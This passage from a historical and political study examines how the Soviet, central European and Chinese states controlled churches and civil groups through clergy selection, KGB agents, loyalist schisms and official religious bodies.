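The best evidence that Chinese organizations can change policy comes from the December 2023 revision of the 2016 Charity Law. In *Listening and Learning*, Teets (2024) compared successive drafts of the revision with reports from expert conferences and interviewed people at five organizations. The experts pressed for easier public fundraising. The revised law lets more types of organization apply for permission to raise money from the public, and lets charities apply after one year instead of two. The China Foundation Forum, a network of foundations, found that two articles in the second draft repeated its suggestions almost word for word.

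Teets mostly counted how often topics appeared in the reports and drafts, which cannot rule out that officials already wanted these changes. The government was keen to raise private donations, so easier fundraising suited it too. Officials also raised the question of which level of the civil affairs administration should supervise charities. This question came up repeatedly in the drafts before the experts showed much interest in it, and they were discussing it by the last round.

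The people Teets interviewed said that invited meetings with officials were the most effective channel, but only well-connected or well-funded groups were invited. Friends of Nature, for instance, had a policy office and personal contacts in government. Smaller groups could comment online or join a conference, and often learned whether they had had any effect only by reading the next draft. Officials miss information this way even if they silence nobody, because they hear mainly from people they already know. Teets thinks the preference for such exclusive channels under Xi has made the feedback less complete.

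Other studies also find that citizens can influence officials. In a 2019 study of health-care policy, Yoel Kornreich found that officials were more likely to revise a proposal when more online comments asked for the change. In *Authoritarian Parochialism*, Melanie Manion concluded from surveys of 5,130 members of local congresses in China that many see themselves as their constituents' delegates and act accordingly. Her evidence concerns state bodies and relies partly on members' accounts of their own work.

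Dimitrov, by contrast, considers the channels that the public can see mainly "authoritarian dramaturgy", staged to make the government look responsive. He thinks the useful information travels through internal reports. He cites the protests of late 2022 against China's zero-COVID policy. In his view, the leaders already knew the policy was deeply unpopular, and the protests gave them a pretext to end it and appear responsive. The police still detained some of the organizers.

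The same consultation can give participants influence and serve as display, since a government may accept a useful technical suggestion and publicize that it did. Participants know well that there are limits to what it will accept. A representative of the China Foundation Forum told Teets's team that neither a famous name nor a large number of comments would save a proposal too far ahead of what the government was willing to adopt.

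## How the Soviet state selected and recruited Orthodox clergy

The Soviet state controlled the Russian Orthodox Church by deciding who could train as a priest, lead a diocese or travel abroad. For decades, some bishops also reported to the government on the Church. The state gave the Church no money, and unlike Nashi, which the Kremlin founded, the Church was more than nine centuries old when the state took control of it.

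### From destruction to management

After the 1917 revolution the Bolsheviks tried to break the Church by confiscating its property, shooting or imprisoning many of its clergy and backing the Renovationists, a rival faction. When Patriarch Tikhon died in 1925, they did not let the bishops elect a successor, and Metropolitan Sergius (Stragorodsky), a senior bishop, became acting head. The police arrested him late in 1926, released him the following spring and let him form a synod, a governing council of bishops.

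In July 1927 Sergius published a declaration of loyalty, writing that Orthodox believers wanted to recognize the Soviet Union as their civil motherland, "whose joys and successes are our joys and successes". Many clergy thought he had given away the Church's independence. Some stopped naming him in their services, and about 2,500 parishes joined the largest group of objectors, the Josephites. The police soon arrested the group's leaders. *The ROC and the KGB*, an article on the Church's dealings with the secret services, attributes the creation of Sergius's synod to a coup inside the Church that the secret police helped organize.

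The declaration did not protect the clergy who accepted it. Patock, in *The Bishops of the Moscow Patriarchate Today*, counted 507 bishops who lived in the Soviet Union between 1918 and 1943. About 292 of them perished or disappeared, and by the end of 1939 no more than four were still in office.

The German invasion of June 1941 gave Stalin reasons to change his policy toward the Church. Sergius called on believers to defend the country on the first day of the war, eleven days before Stalin addressed the nation, and parishes raised money for the army. Under German occupation, believers reopened thousands of churches. As the Red Army won back this territory, the government would have to close them again or find someone to run them. Stalin also wanted goodwill from Britain and the United States, where religious persecution had damaged the Soviet Union's reputation. Historians disagree about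 how much each reason mattered.

On 4 September 1943 Stalin settled the plan for a new state body with two close associates and Georgy Karpov, the state security officer responsible for the Church. That night he received Sergius and two other metropolitans in the Kremlin. According to Karpov's record, the metropolitans said they would need a month to assemble a council of bishops, and Stalin asked whether they could work at a Bolshevik tempo. Nineteen bishops met four days later and elected Sergius patriarch. Over the next three years the Church ordained 40 bishops, and another 42 returned from what the Church called retirement, which usually meant exile, prison or a camp.

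Karpov chaired the new Council for the Affairs of the Russian Orthodox Church while remaining a state security officer. Sergius died in 1944, and a larger church council met early in 1945 to choose his successor. RISU's *Moscow Patriarchate created by NKVD agents, according to SBU documents*, from a Ukrainian religious news service, describes orders that a historian found in the archive of Ukraine's security service. Under these orders, local security officers had to find delegates with religious authority who had also proved themselves in "intelligence or patriotic work", and to ensure that agents predominated. In 1965 the government merged Karpov's old council with its counterpart for other faiths to form the Council for Religious Affairs, whose commissioners supervised clergy in every region.

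### From the seminary to the bishop's palace

By the 1980s the Church had three seminaries, down from eight in the 1950s. According to Patock, nobody could enter one without the commissioner's approval. A rejected applicant could apply again or look for a bishop willing to ordain him without a seminary course. University graduates had particular trouble, since an educated convert contradicted the official view that religion was a relic of the past. Cautious bishops did much of the commissioners' screening for them. Georgy Edelstein, a teacher of Jewish origin, said that 22 bishops had turned him away before Archbishop Khrizostom ordained him.

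An ordained priest also needed a registration certificate from the commissioner to serve in a parish or lawfully hold services. The commissioner could withdraw it without going to court. A priest who lost it had to find other work quickly, because the law treated unemployment as parasitism. In 1965 two Moscow priests, Gleb Yakunin and Nikolai Eshliman, protested in open letters that the Council was using registration to choose the clergy and was giving bishops unlawful oral orders. Patriarch Alexy I suspended both men the following year. Yakunin did not get a parish again until 1987.

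The synod formally appointed bishops, but the patriarch first cleared the names with the Council. In March 1960, for example, Alexy I wrote to its chairman, Vladimir Kuroedov, about two vacant dioceses. He enclosed the service record of a monk he wanted to promote, and explained that the bishop of Penza wished to move to Kaluga because he had to keep travelling to Moscow to see doctors. The state also pressed candidates on the synod. Khrizostom later said that the whole synod had opposed Methodius of Voronezh, whom he called a KGB officer and an atheist, but had been forced to accept him.

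A bishop who preached too well, ordained too many priests or took too much interest in young people could expect the commissioner to summon and warn him. If he carried on, the Council had him transferred. Khrizostom, who had ordained many educated men, spent five years in Irkutsk, in Siberia.

In 1961, under government pressure, a council of bishops removed priests from parish management and left them responsible only for services. Lay committees took over the accounts, the building and the hiring of the priest. Local authorities could reject committee members, which gave the state closer control of parish money. A compliant committee could also agree to close its own church, which made the closure look lawful. Officials closed more than 6,000 Orthodox churches between 1958 and 1964.

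Archbishop Yermogen of Kaluga collected ten bishops' signatures for a letter protesting the 1961 reform, but most signatories withdrew and only two stood by him. He lost his diocese in 1965. Armes writes in *Chekists in Cassocks* that the archbishop of Tallinn, the future Patriarch Alexy II, had demanded Yermogen's retirement.

The Church lived on believers' offerings and candle sales, and it paid large sums into the official Soviet Peace Fund. Funding sources are a useful guide to state control of a Russian charity or a Chinese union, but a poor one for the Church. The state could control the Church's income without contributing to it because it controlled the people who handled the money.

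Travel abroad needed the most approvals. According to a November 1987 document cited by Armes, the Church needed the consent of the foreign ministry, the KGB, the Council for Religious Affairs and the Central Committee's propaganda department to send priests to parishes in Brazil and Uruguay. A refusal could also hold back a career. Patock found that 14 of the 76 bishops in office in 1987, including the patriarch, had worked in the Church's department for external relations before their promotion, and eight had served at its mission in Jerusalem.

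### The Furov report

The Council's view of the bishops became public in 1979, when a report by V. Furov, one of its deputy chairmen, appeared in the West. Furov had written the report, which covered 1974 and early 1975, for the Party's Central Committee. He claimed that the Council had complete control over the choice of the synod's permanent members, and he sorted the bishops into three groups.

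Bishops in the first group were loyal in word and deed, kept strictly to the law and understood that the state did not want religion to grow, so they did nothing special to promote it. Those in the second group were also loyal and law-abiding, but they encouraged their priests and tried to attract young people. Those in the third tried to get round the laws, and deceived or even bribed officials. Of the 57 bishops Furov named, at most 17 belonged to the first group, so by the state's own account at least 40 of the men it had approved for office were still trying to strengthen the Church or evade the rules.

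Some of the younger bishops worried Furov most. The Church had trained them for work abroad, in a postgraduate course that seems to have included political instruction, and officials had trusted them to travel. At home they ordained priests, built up good choirs and criticized the 1961 reform. Officials could screen out open opponents, but they could not predict how a quiet candidate would behave once he had a diocese.

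Patock, an Augustinian priest who had compiled biographies of the Russian bishops, warned that the Furov report belonged to a Soviet genre of success stories in which officials exaggerated their own effectiveness. If Furov was exaggerating, however, he would have had more reason to inflate the number of loyal bishops than to reduce it. *Are the Furov Reports Authentic?* (Oppenheim, 1991) examines whether the documents were genuine.

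### What the KGB asked of its agents

The Council dealt with the Church openly, while the KGB worked through secret agents. The KGB's Fifth Directorate, which handled political dissent, had a department for religion. Armes thinks it reasonable to assume that the KGB recruited many future bishops in the seminaries, but notes that no documents had yet confirmed this.

Khrizostom gave the fullest account by a serving bishop. In an interview in April 1992 he said the KGB had given him the code name "Restorer". He wrote accounts of his foreign trips and meetings with foreign visitors, reported on Church organizations and assessed potential contacts. He said he spoke badly only of the Church's enemies, which for him included the KGB's own men in the clergy. The newspaper's headline quoted him as saying that he had been an agent but not an informer.

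Agents also dealt with disputes inside the Church. In 1983 a KGB officer reported on monks at the Pskov Caves Monastery who had complained to the patriarch about their superior. After two agents, "Drozdov" and "Skala", carried out "educational work" and made recommendations, four of the monks went to other parishes, two stayed and four had to leave the diocese. Church authorities could make these transfers themselves, so the monks would have seen only ordinary discipline.

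Abroad, the KGB cared most about the World Council of Churches (WCC), a Geneva-based body that brings together Protestant and Orthodox churches. The Russian delegates were to steer its attention towards disarmament and American racism and away from religious freedom in the Soviet Union. In January 1973 the KGB recorded sending agents "Magistr" and "Mikhailov" to WCC events in Thailand and India, where they also collected information on individual leaders' characters. In 1975 Yakunin and the layman Lev Regelson wrote to the WCC's assembly in Nairobi about persecution, and the Soviet delegation worked to keep the subject off the agenda.

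The Soviet government responded more sharply at home. In January 1976, *Religious Freedom in USSR* (Kuroedov 1976), an article in the government newspaper *Izvestia*, defended Soviet law on religion as fair and attacked both men by name. Yakunin went to prison in 1979.

KGB officers reported great success at the WCC. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The KGB's Agents in Cassocks*, a 1992 commentary based on a conversation with Yakunin, KGB records listed 47 agents in the Russian delegation to the 1983 assembly in Vancouver and credited them with blocking resolutions on Afghanistan and religious persecution. Armes prints that figure with a "sic" and adds that the KGB claimed to have helped elect the WCC's general secretary the following year. Officers had an interest in taking credit for such results. Most WCC votes belonged to churches outside the Soviet bloc, many of them churches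 in poorer countries that were already more concerned with racism and disarmament than with Soviet believers.

### The 1992 code names

These reports became public because of the failed coup of August 1991. A parliamentary commission under Lev Ponomarev investigated the KGB's part in the coup, and Yakunin, by then a member of parliament, searched the files on religion. Wallace Daniel's *Freedom and the Captive Mind*, a biography of Yakunin, describes files with documents missing or wrongly labelled. The Council for Religious Affairs had destroyed some of its papers, and Yakunin never found the registers that linked code names to real names. The commission had access to the files for about four months. Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament, ended it shortly after meeting Patriarch Alexy II and the head of foreign intelligence.

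Without the registers, the journalist Alexander Nezhny identified agents by comparing KGB reports, which recorded which agent went on which foreign trip, with the Church's official journal, which printed the names of the bishops who travelled. A single trip by a large delegation could not identify an agent, but each further trip ruled out more candidates. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Metropolitan Pitirim, head of the Church's publishing department, was the only bishop who had taken part in every meeting and activity ascribed to "Abbat". By the same method, "Adamant" was Metropolitan Yuvenaly and "Antonov" was Metropolitan Filaret of Kyiv, both also members of the synod.

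The method works well only for frequent travellers, and it depends on accurate records. Armes and the Yakunin biography both quote an entry with the same four code names about a visit to Moscow by Philip Potter, the WCC's general secretary. Armes dates it to 1980 and the biography to 1973. Potter held the post in both years, so the wording alone does not settle the date.

Even a correct match shows only that the KGB listed a man as an agent and what its officers wrote about him. An officer could exaggerate an agent's usefulness, and an agent could report selectively, as Khrizostom said he had. Estimates of collaboration also depend on which clergy are counted and how collaboration is defined. Yakunin told a press conference that nine out of ten men at the top of the hierarchy were agents, but put the share of priests who cooperated at 20 percent. Edelstein put it at half of the clergy on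 one occasion and all of them on another. Since every priest had to deal with the commissioner, "cooperation" could mean anything from a routine interview to informing on parishioners.

According to Euromaidan Press (2018), Khrizostom urged his fellow bishops to examine the Church's own records, and they referred the matter to a committee that never began work.

### Alexy II and Kirill

The commission's most disputed identification was of the agent "Drozdov" as Alexy II, who had become patriarch in 1990. Alexy had written his thesis on a nineteenth-century metropolitan whose surname was Drozdov. The Pskov monastery report mentions the agent, and in February 1988 the KGB's chairman gave "Drozdov" a certificate of honour. Some Church officials suggested that an over-zealous officer had padded his monthly reports by adding Alexy's name. Padding might explain the monastery report, but it explains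 the chairman's award less convincingly.

Evidence from Estonia, where Alexy was born and began his career, later strengthened the case. Grey Dynamics' *Russian Orthodox Church* describes a document found there as the first publicly available evidence that he was a full agent and not just a passive collaborator. The KGB's Estonian branch reported recruiting "Drozdov" in 1958 and hoped he would become bishop of Tallinn. The report did not give his real name, but the biographical details fit Alexy, who became bishop of Tallinn in 1961. Clerical Whispers (2025), a church news blog, reports that the Church called the documents forgeries. It also quotes the head of the Keston Institute, a British centre that studied religion under communism, as saying that Moscow's bishops customarily reported to the KGB. The published evidence makes it very probable that Alexy was "Drozdov", but what he told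 the KGB over thirty years is mostly unknown.

The evidence on his successor, Kirill, is thinner. Kirill went to Geneva in 1971, aged 24, to represent the Church at the WCC. In February 2023 two Swiss newspapers, *Sonntagszeitung* and *Le Matin Dimanche*, reported that a police file in the Swiss federal archives "confirms" he worked for the KGB, according to an agency report in The Moscow Times, *Russian Patriarch Kirill Spied in Switzerland for KGB in 70s* (2023). The Church declined to comment, and the WCC said it had no information. International Business Times reported that Kirill's nephew denied his uncle had been an agent.

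*Russia's church leader Patriarch Kirill spied for KGB in Geneva in 1970s* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023) reports that the Swiss police file on Kirill held 37 records from 1969 to 1989, most of them about visas and entry to Switzerland. *Introduction*, from a scholarly book on the policing of religion in the Soviet Union, notes that the records gave no specific details of his work as an agent. The police may have had good sources or may simply have suspected any Soviet priest in Geneva.

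The older evidence is the code name "Mikhailov", which appears in the KGB's entries on the WCC and which Russian researchers have long attributed to Kirill. The Swiss file supports that identification but does not show anything he did.

### Whether compromise saved the Church

Defenders of the bishops argue that the Church could not have survived without their silence. In *Izvestia* in June 1991, Alexy II said that the Church had had to give way on some things to protect others, and he asked forgiveness of those whom its compromises had hurt. Armes thought this fell far short of repentance and noted that Alexy described the past policies as acts taken under pressure to preserve the Church.

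Patock made a similar case before the archives opened. The state could close what remained of the Church at any time, and bishops who spoke out achieved little. When Alexy I reminded a Soviet audience in 1960 of the Church's place in Russian history, they hissed him. The government then forced out Metropolitan Nikolai, Alexy's likely successor. Because the official Church still existed, people from atheist families could be baptized and receive the sacraments there in the 1980s.

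Dissident priests replied that the bishops had not only kept silent but had also suspended Yakunin, retired Yermogen and told foreigners that Soviet believers were free. The writer Zoya Krakhmalnikova, who was sentenced to exile for publishing a Christian journal, rejected the excuse that the bishops were captives of the state. She wrote that she had never seen the patriarch in handcuffs but had seen him blessing crowds from a government limousine. Yakunin wanted the guilty bishops to confess and the worst of them to step down, but he did not ask for revenge.

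The chronology only partly supports the claim that loyalty protected the Church. Sergius declared his loyalty in 1927, and the state then destroyed almost the entire hierarchy. It stopped because it needed the Church during the war. The bishops were also loyal under Khrushchev, yet the state closed thousands of churches with the help of a reform they had approved. Still, loyalty probably made the 1943 settlement possible, since Stalin was unlikely to restore a Church whose leader had opposed him.

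Some believers refused any compromise and survived underground. The Ukrainian Greek Catholics, whose church the state abolished in 1946, reappeared in large numbers in 1989. They had endured decades of arrests, however, and had support from Rome and emigrants that Russian Orthodox believers could not count on. The KGB had agents even inside the True Orthodox Church, an underground body that rejected the official hierarchy. The Wilson Center holds notes by Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain, that include code names of such agents.

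## Splitting churches with loyalist factions

The Soviet state tried to set Orthodox priests against their bishops before it learned to manage the bishops themselves. Communist governments in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia later organized loyal Catholic priests for a similar purpose. The full method has five steps.

1. Find a real grievance inside the church.
2. Back the clergy who hold it.
3. Give them buildings, newspapers and permission to meet.
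4. Arrest the people who could lead the opposition to them.
5. Announce that the church itself has split, so that the state seems to be a bystander.

The grievance lets the police work with people who would refuse to be informers. It also makes the final announcement believable, because the disagreement is real.

### Trotsky's plan

Most Orthodox parish priests were married, but bishops came from among the monks, so an ordinary priest had little hope of becoming one. A widowed priest could not remarry. Resentment of these rules predated Soviet rule. *Counter-reformation in Russian Orthodoxy* (Freeze, 1995) cites a May 1917 assembly of clergy and laity in Mogilev, which declared that marriage should not stop a man from becoming a bishop. Other reformers wanted services in modern Russian or a Church more sympathetic to socialism.

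The secret police were already looking for clergy they could use against the church. In the memo *On the Need to Destroy Religion by Force*, the senior officer Samsonov (1920) doubted that the police could break religion from the centre through high-ranking figures, which left the parish clergy as the alternative.

The famine of 1921–22 gave the Soviet government an opportunity to split the Russian Orthodox Church. In February 1922 the government ordered the confiscation of church valuables, officially to buy grain, and Patriarch Tikhon objected to giving up consecrated objects. In March Leon Trotsky, who directed the campaign, told the Politburo that it should aim to split the clergy over the confiscation. He reasoned that priests who publicly supported it would be unable to return to the patriarch's side.

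Later that month he proposed a fuller plan, which the priest and church historian Alexander Mazyrin (2018) quotes in *Святой патриарх Тихон и обновленческий раскол*. The party would push clergy loyal to the regime to break completely with the hierarchy, hold their own council and elect new leaders. Once these clergy had defeated the patriarch's supporters, the party would strike at the loyal clergy too. The Politburo approved the plan.

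Yevgeny Tuchkov, a former baker of about 30 with four years of schooling, ran the section of the secret police (then called the GPU) that carried out the plan. Trotsky chaired a secret commission on the schism, and Ivanov published its minutes from May to October 1922 in *Top secret. Keep in secret* (2022). On 29 May two GPU chiefs, one of them Samsonov, sent a telegram on instigating the split. It called for extreme caution so that nobody could accuse the Soviet authorities of interfering in religious affairs, according to *It is necessary to act with extreme caution in order to protect* (2024).

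### The coup of May 1922

The reformers became known as Renovationists, or as the Living Church, the name of their first journal and of their largest early group. Some had already testified against fellow clergy at trials over the valuables. Between 12 and 18 May 1922, a few of them visited Tikhon three times while he was under arrest and told him that the Church could not function without a head. He agreed to hand over his powers temporarily, but to Metropolitan Agafangel of Yaroslavl, a senior bishop.

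According to Mazyrin, Tikhon authorized the priests to collect the synod's *dela* from his sealed office and pass them on, because Agafangel was not in Moscow. *Dela* means both "files" and "affairs". Tikhon meant the papers, but the priests announced that he had put them in charge of the Church's affairs, and newspapers reported the transfer as an agreement. Mazyrin admires Tikhon, whom his Church regards as a saint. But Walters's *The Living Church 1922-1946*, which is much less partisan, also describes a coup in which the group claimed powers that Tikhon had given to Agafangel. Agafangel protested, and the police arrested him.

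The new Higher Church Administration then demanded recognition from every diocese. In a secret circular that summer, the Ukrainian Communist Party told local committees to let only Renovationists hold meetings and to arrest Tikhon's supporters. In Petrograd, Metropolitan Veniamin excommunicated members of the new administration. A court convicted him of resisting the confiscations, and a firing squad shot him in August. By then 37 of 97 ruling bishops had recognized the new administration, 36 had refused and 24 had not taken a position. Those who recognized it included Metropolitan Sergius, the future patriarch.

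The faction began to divide almost at once. Vladimir Krasnitsky, who led the Living Church group, cared mainly about power for married priests. Bishop Antonin Granovsky, who cared more about worship, left to form his own league, and the popular preacher Alexander Vvedensky founded a third group. The GPU at first let them quarrel because this made each group need its favour, but in October it pushed them back together. Freeze found that a commission heard a report from Tuchkov that month and ordered support for the Renovationists and a purge of Tikhon's supporters from parish councils.

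### The council of 1923 and the loss of the parishes

By early 1923 the Renovationists held all but four or five of Moscow's churches. Their council, which met from 29 April to 9 May, declared loyalty to the Soviet state, called capitalism a mortal sin, allowed married bishops, adopted the Western calendar and stripped Tikhon of his clerical orders.

In June the government released Tikhon after he recanted his opposition to Soviet rule. *Living Church Movement*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the decision to the Politburo's worry that the Renovationists had become too strong. Walters points to foreign pressure and suggests that officials may have realized that only Tikhon had the support of ordinary believers. These explanations are compatible, since a government that wanted a divided Church had reason to strengthen whichever side was losing. Tikhon condemned the Renovationists, and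 large numbers of believers left them. Many clergy, including Sergius, also returned to him.

| Date | Churches held by the Renovationists | Account |
|---|---|---|
| May 1923 | Nearly 70 percent | *Living Church Movement* |
| Early 1925 | One third | Walters |
| January 1927 | 21 percent, in the Russian Republic | Walters |
| 1944 | Virtually none | Walters |

These figures count buildings and registrations, not worshippers. Freeze gives a total close to the one for 1927, 6,245 of 28,743 parishes, but warns that many of these had few lay members and owed their status to official favour. The faction was weakest in central Russia. According to its own records for 1927, it held 8.5 percent of parishes in the Moscow diocese and 1.5 percent in Tver. A parish needed at least 20 members to keep its church open, so it usually lost the building once the laity left.

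### Why believers left

Police reports from 1922 suggest that many believers had guessed that the Soviet authorities were behind the split. In Petrograd province, according to one report quoted by Freeze, peasants saw Tikhon and the clergy on trial as martyrs and the progressive clergy as traitors and Soviet agents. According to another report, from Vologda, the movement had affected only the city. The police had little reason to invent bad news about their own project. *Main Features of the Development of the Renovationist Movement in the Orthodox Church*, a study of the Altai region in Siberia, likewise found that believers returned to Tikhon at the first opportunity.

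The reforms also put people off. Priests cared a great deal about allowing married bishops, but this mattered little to their parishioners, who were attached to the old calendar, the familiar liturgy and the relics of saints. In March 1923 a Renovationist assembly in Vladimir voted by 43 to 17 to confiscate all relics in the diocese and store them in the cathedral. Krasnitsky's group expected laypeople to obey their priest in parish business, although the Church council of 1917–18 had just given them more say. In 1924 the Renovationist leaders complained to the patriarch of Constantinople, who was then supporting them, that Tikhon had entrusted the fate of the Church to "the crowd".

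Walters thinks the faction's main weakness was that it was a movement of intellectuals. He also stresses that no church council had sanctioned it when it took power. It is hard to say how much the reforms would have hurt the faction without police backing, since believers encountered both at the same time. Von Geldern, in *Living Church*, argues that the link between the two did lasting harm by discrediting reforms that the Orthodox Church badly needed.

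### Why the state dropped the faction

The Renovationists mainly offered the government loyalty, and by 1923 Tikhon was offering it too. After Sergius's declaration of loyalty in 1927, the state could deal with a leader whom most believers accepted. Openly favouring the Renovationists had also become a liability. In July 1924 the commission on church affairs told the secret police to avoid obvious support for the group and to check its denunciations before arresting anyone.

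The Renovationists remained useful for putting pressure on Patriarch Tikhon. In 1924 Tikhon negotiated with Krasnitsky about a joint church council, which dismayed his own followers. Mazyrin reports a church tradition in which Tikhon explained that the authorities had promised to free imprisoned bishops if he accepted Krasnitsky. In 1927, according to Walters, Renovationists helped bring about the arrest of many Orthodox prelates.

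The purges of the 1930s hit both churches. After Stalin's 1943 settlement with Sergius, the authorities kept Vvedensky in Ulyanovsk, where they had evacuated him, while most of his remaining parishes joined the patriarchate. "Renovationism has collapsed," he admitted. He died in July 1946, and the last Renovationist service took place that October.

The operation failed to replace the Orthodox Church, but Trotsky had never intended a lasting replacement. His plan did throw the Church into disorder for several years while the police removed its leaders.

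### Sincere Renovationists

In August 1922 the GPU reported that its recruits included many drunkards and men with grudges against their bishops. But Walters, drawing on the memoirs of Anatoly Levitin, who knew many of the leaders, considers Antonin sincere and morally upright. Levitin himself joined the movement in 1933, when membership brought little advantage. By 1935 he had decided that it was a deception, and he later returned to the patriarchal Church.

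The leaders' pasts make their motives harder to judge. Before the revolution, several had belonged to the Black Hundreds, a violent monarchist movement, and they may have wanted an alliance with whatever government was in power. Mazyrin notes in *Soviet Renovationism* that historians still disagree about whether Renovationism was a church movement or a police operation. It was probably both, since the police created the opportunity and made the arrests but did not invent the movement's demands.

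### Priests' fronts in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

After 1945 the new communist governments in central Europe faced a Catholic Church whose head lived in Rome, out of their reach. They mostly founded associations for priests rather than rival churches. Member priests stayed in their parishes, said the same Mass and signed political statements, so parishioners did not have to choose between two churches, as Russians had. Membership figures are estimates, and committed members are hard to distinguish from priests who attended a meeting under pressure.

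| Group | Approximate membership | What members received |
|---|---|---|
| Polish "patriot priests", 1949–1956 | 1,000 at the peak, about a tenth of the clergy | Holidays, medical care, medals, tax relief, posts in the charity Caritas |
| PAX (Poland), mainly lay Catholics | A few thousand in the 1950s, perhaps 15,000 by 1980 | A publishing house, a daily newspaper, businesses with tax privileges, seats in parliament |
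| Hungarian "peace priests", from 1950 | A few hundred at the start, probably never more than a tenth of the clergy as committed members | Better parishes, posts in diocesan offices, seats in parliament |
| Pacem in Terris (Czechoslovakia), 1971–1989 | Perhaps a third of the clergy at its height, or about 1,000 priests | Better parishes, posts in diocesan offices, travel abroad |

The Polish patriot priests belonged to a section of the official veterans' union, which attracted former army chaplains and survivors of Nazi camps. They too had a real grievance, because the Vatican had not appointed permanent Polish bishops in the territories that Poland took from Germany in 1945. Many Poles who disliked communism also resented this. In January 1950 the government seized Caritas, the Church's charity, and put cooperative priests in charge. The government arrested Poland's primate, Cardinal Stefan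 Wyszyński, in 1953 and freed him in October 1956, after a change of Party leadership. The patriot priests' organization soon fell apart.

PAX lasted much longer because it had its own income. Its founder, Bolesław Piasecki, had led a far-right movement before the war, and the Soviet authorities arrested him in 1944 and then let him go. He offered to bring Catholics into the new order, and in return the government allowed him to publish. PAX printed Catholic authors such as Graham Greene whom Poles could hardly find elsewhere, and many people bought its books without sharing its politics. In 1953 it took over the independent Catholic weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny*, whose editors had refused to print an obituary of Stalin. The original editors got it back in 1956.

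Some members of PAX were young Catholics who believed they could reconcile socialism with their faith. One of them, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, came to oppose its leader, Bolesław Piasecki, and was expelled in 1955. In 1989 he became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc.

In Hungary the government founded the peace priest movement in the summer of 1950, while it was interning monks and nuns and pressing the bishops for an agreement. From 1951 important church appointments needed state consent, so officials could place peace priests in the offices that ran the dioceses. A bishop's own deputy might then report on him. During the 1956 uprising Cardinal József Mindszenty ordered the most prominent peace priests out of their posts. The movement returned under new names after Soviet troops crushed the revolt. The Vatican later excommunicated three peace priests who refused to give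 up their seats in parliament.

Czechoslovakia paid all clergy from 1949 and required a state licence for their work, so any priest could lose both his salary and his right to work. Its first peace movement for priests collapsed during the reforms of 1968. The government sponsored a new one in 1971 and named it Pacem in Terris, after Pope John XXIII's 1963 letter on peace. On 8 March 1982 the Vatican's Congregation for the Clergy forbade priests to join associations with political aims, even ones that claimed to promote peace or social progress. The government argued that the ban did not apply to Pacem in Terris. Cardinal František Tomášek, the archbishop of Prague, told his priests that it did, and many left. The remaining members dissolved the association in December 1989, weeks after the communists began to lose power.

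### The Lviv synod of 1946

In western Ukraine, the Soviet government decided to abolish the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, which worships much as the Orthodox do but accepts the pope's authority under a union of 1596. In April 1945 the police arrested Metropolitan Josyf Slipyj and the church's other bishops in the region. A month later three priests, led by Havryil Kostelnyk, formed an "Initiative Group" for reunion with the Orthodox Church. The authorities recognized the group as the church's only administration, and the police pressed priests to join. Nearly 1,000 did, while several hundred others refused and risked arrest.

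On 8–10 March 1946, 216 priests and 19 laypeople met in St George's Cathedral in Lviv and voted to end the union with Rome. None of the Greek Catholic bishops took part. Two members of the Initiative Group had secretly become Orthodox bishops about two weeks earlier. Kostelnyk had argued for years that his church copied too much from Latin Catholicism, and he sincerely wanted change, but he was also under police pressure. An assassin killed him in 1948.

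The campaign began much as it had in 1922, with a real grievance, a small group of priests and the arrest of the bishops. This time the state announced a unanimous reunion and left no rival church open, so parishes that refused to join could not register with anyone else. The Moscow Patriarchate, which the government had tried to break up in 1922, received their buildings.

### When a split held

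Loyalist groups usually shrank when the leaders they had displaced came back, as they did after Tikhon's release in 1923 and Wyszyński's in 1956. In Poland, the political thaw that freed Wyszyński also ended much of the official support for the patriot priests, so his return alone does not explain their collapse. The evidence that the leader's return mattered is stronger in Russia, where the Renovationists kept many of their official advantages for a year after Tikhon's release and still lost parishes.

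Money and appointments could keep priests loyal more easily than parishioners. A priest might join a loyalist faction for a better parish or a passport, but a churchgoer who stayed with one gained almost nothing. Renovationism failed because it needed congregations. Most of the priests' associations, which could do without them, lasted for as long as the state kept up the payments and threats.

An outside religious authority could influence these splits only if believers accepted it. Constantinople's support did not save the Renovationists, but the Vatican's 1982 ban gave Czech and Slovak priests both a reason and an excuse to resign from the regime's clergy association. China's Catholic Patriotic Association, founded in 1957, has survived Vatican condemnation, and the Communist Party has stayed in power throughout.

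Czechoslovakia also offers a rough test of how far a forced merger changed people's beliefs. In 1950 its government copied the Lviv synod and declared the Greek Catholics of Slovakia Orthodox, leaving them without a legal church of their own until 1968. That year the reformist government let parishes vote, and 205 of the 292 concerned chose to return to Rome.

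## China's official churches and the unregistered ones

China's Communist Party also sponsored loyal Christian organizations in the 1950s, and they still exist, unlike the priests' associations of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The state recognizes five religions: Buddhism, Taoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism. Catholics and Protestants each have two national bodies, and a congregation can worship legally only under their supervision. Millions of Christians worship outside these bodies, Protestants in house churches, many of which rent offices or halls, and Catholics in underground communities.

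### How the official bodies began

The official Protestant body, the Three-Self Patriotic Movement, takes its name from nineteenth-century foreign mission strategists, who argued that churches in Asia and Africa should govern themselves, support themselves and spread the faith themselves. In 1950, after talks with Premier Zhou Enlai, Y. T. Wu of the YMCA and other Protestants drafted a manifesto calling on Christians to end their dependence on foreign missions and support the new government. More than 400,000 people signed it. China then entered the Korean War, which cut off the missions' money, and a national conference founded the Movement in 1954.

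Wang Mingdao, a well-known Beijing preacher, refused to join the Three-Self movement. His church had never taken foreign money or had a foreign pastor, so it already met all three principles. He objected to the movement's leaders, whom he considered unbelievers. Police arrested him in 1955, and he spent more than twenty years in prison. The official principle of self-government evidently required independence from foreigners but not from the Party.

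Catholics had a harder choice, because obedience to the pope is part of their doctrine. The government set up the Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association in 1957, and the next year official clergy began consecrating bishops without papal approval. Pope Pius XII condemned both. Ignatius Kung, the bishop of Shanghai, refused to renounce papal authority and spent 30 years in jail, according to ZENIT's *An Analysis of the Current Situation* (2026), an article strongly critical of Beijing.

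Joining the official bodies did not protect anyone for long. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, Red Guards closed the official churches along with the rest and attacked clergy who had cooperated. The official bodies reopened around 1980, and each gained a partner organization. The China Christian Council handles Protestant church life, such as training pastors and printing Bibles, while the Three-Self Movement mainly handles relations with the state. K. H. Ting led both for many years. The Catholic partner is a bishops' conference, which Rome does not recognize.

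### Document 19 and the later regulations

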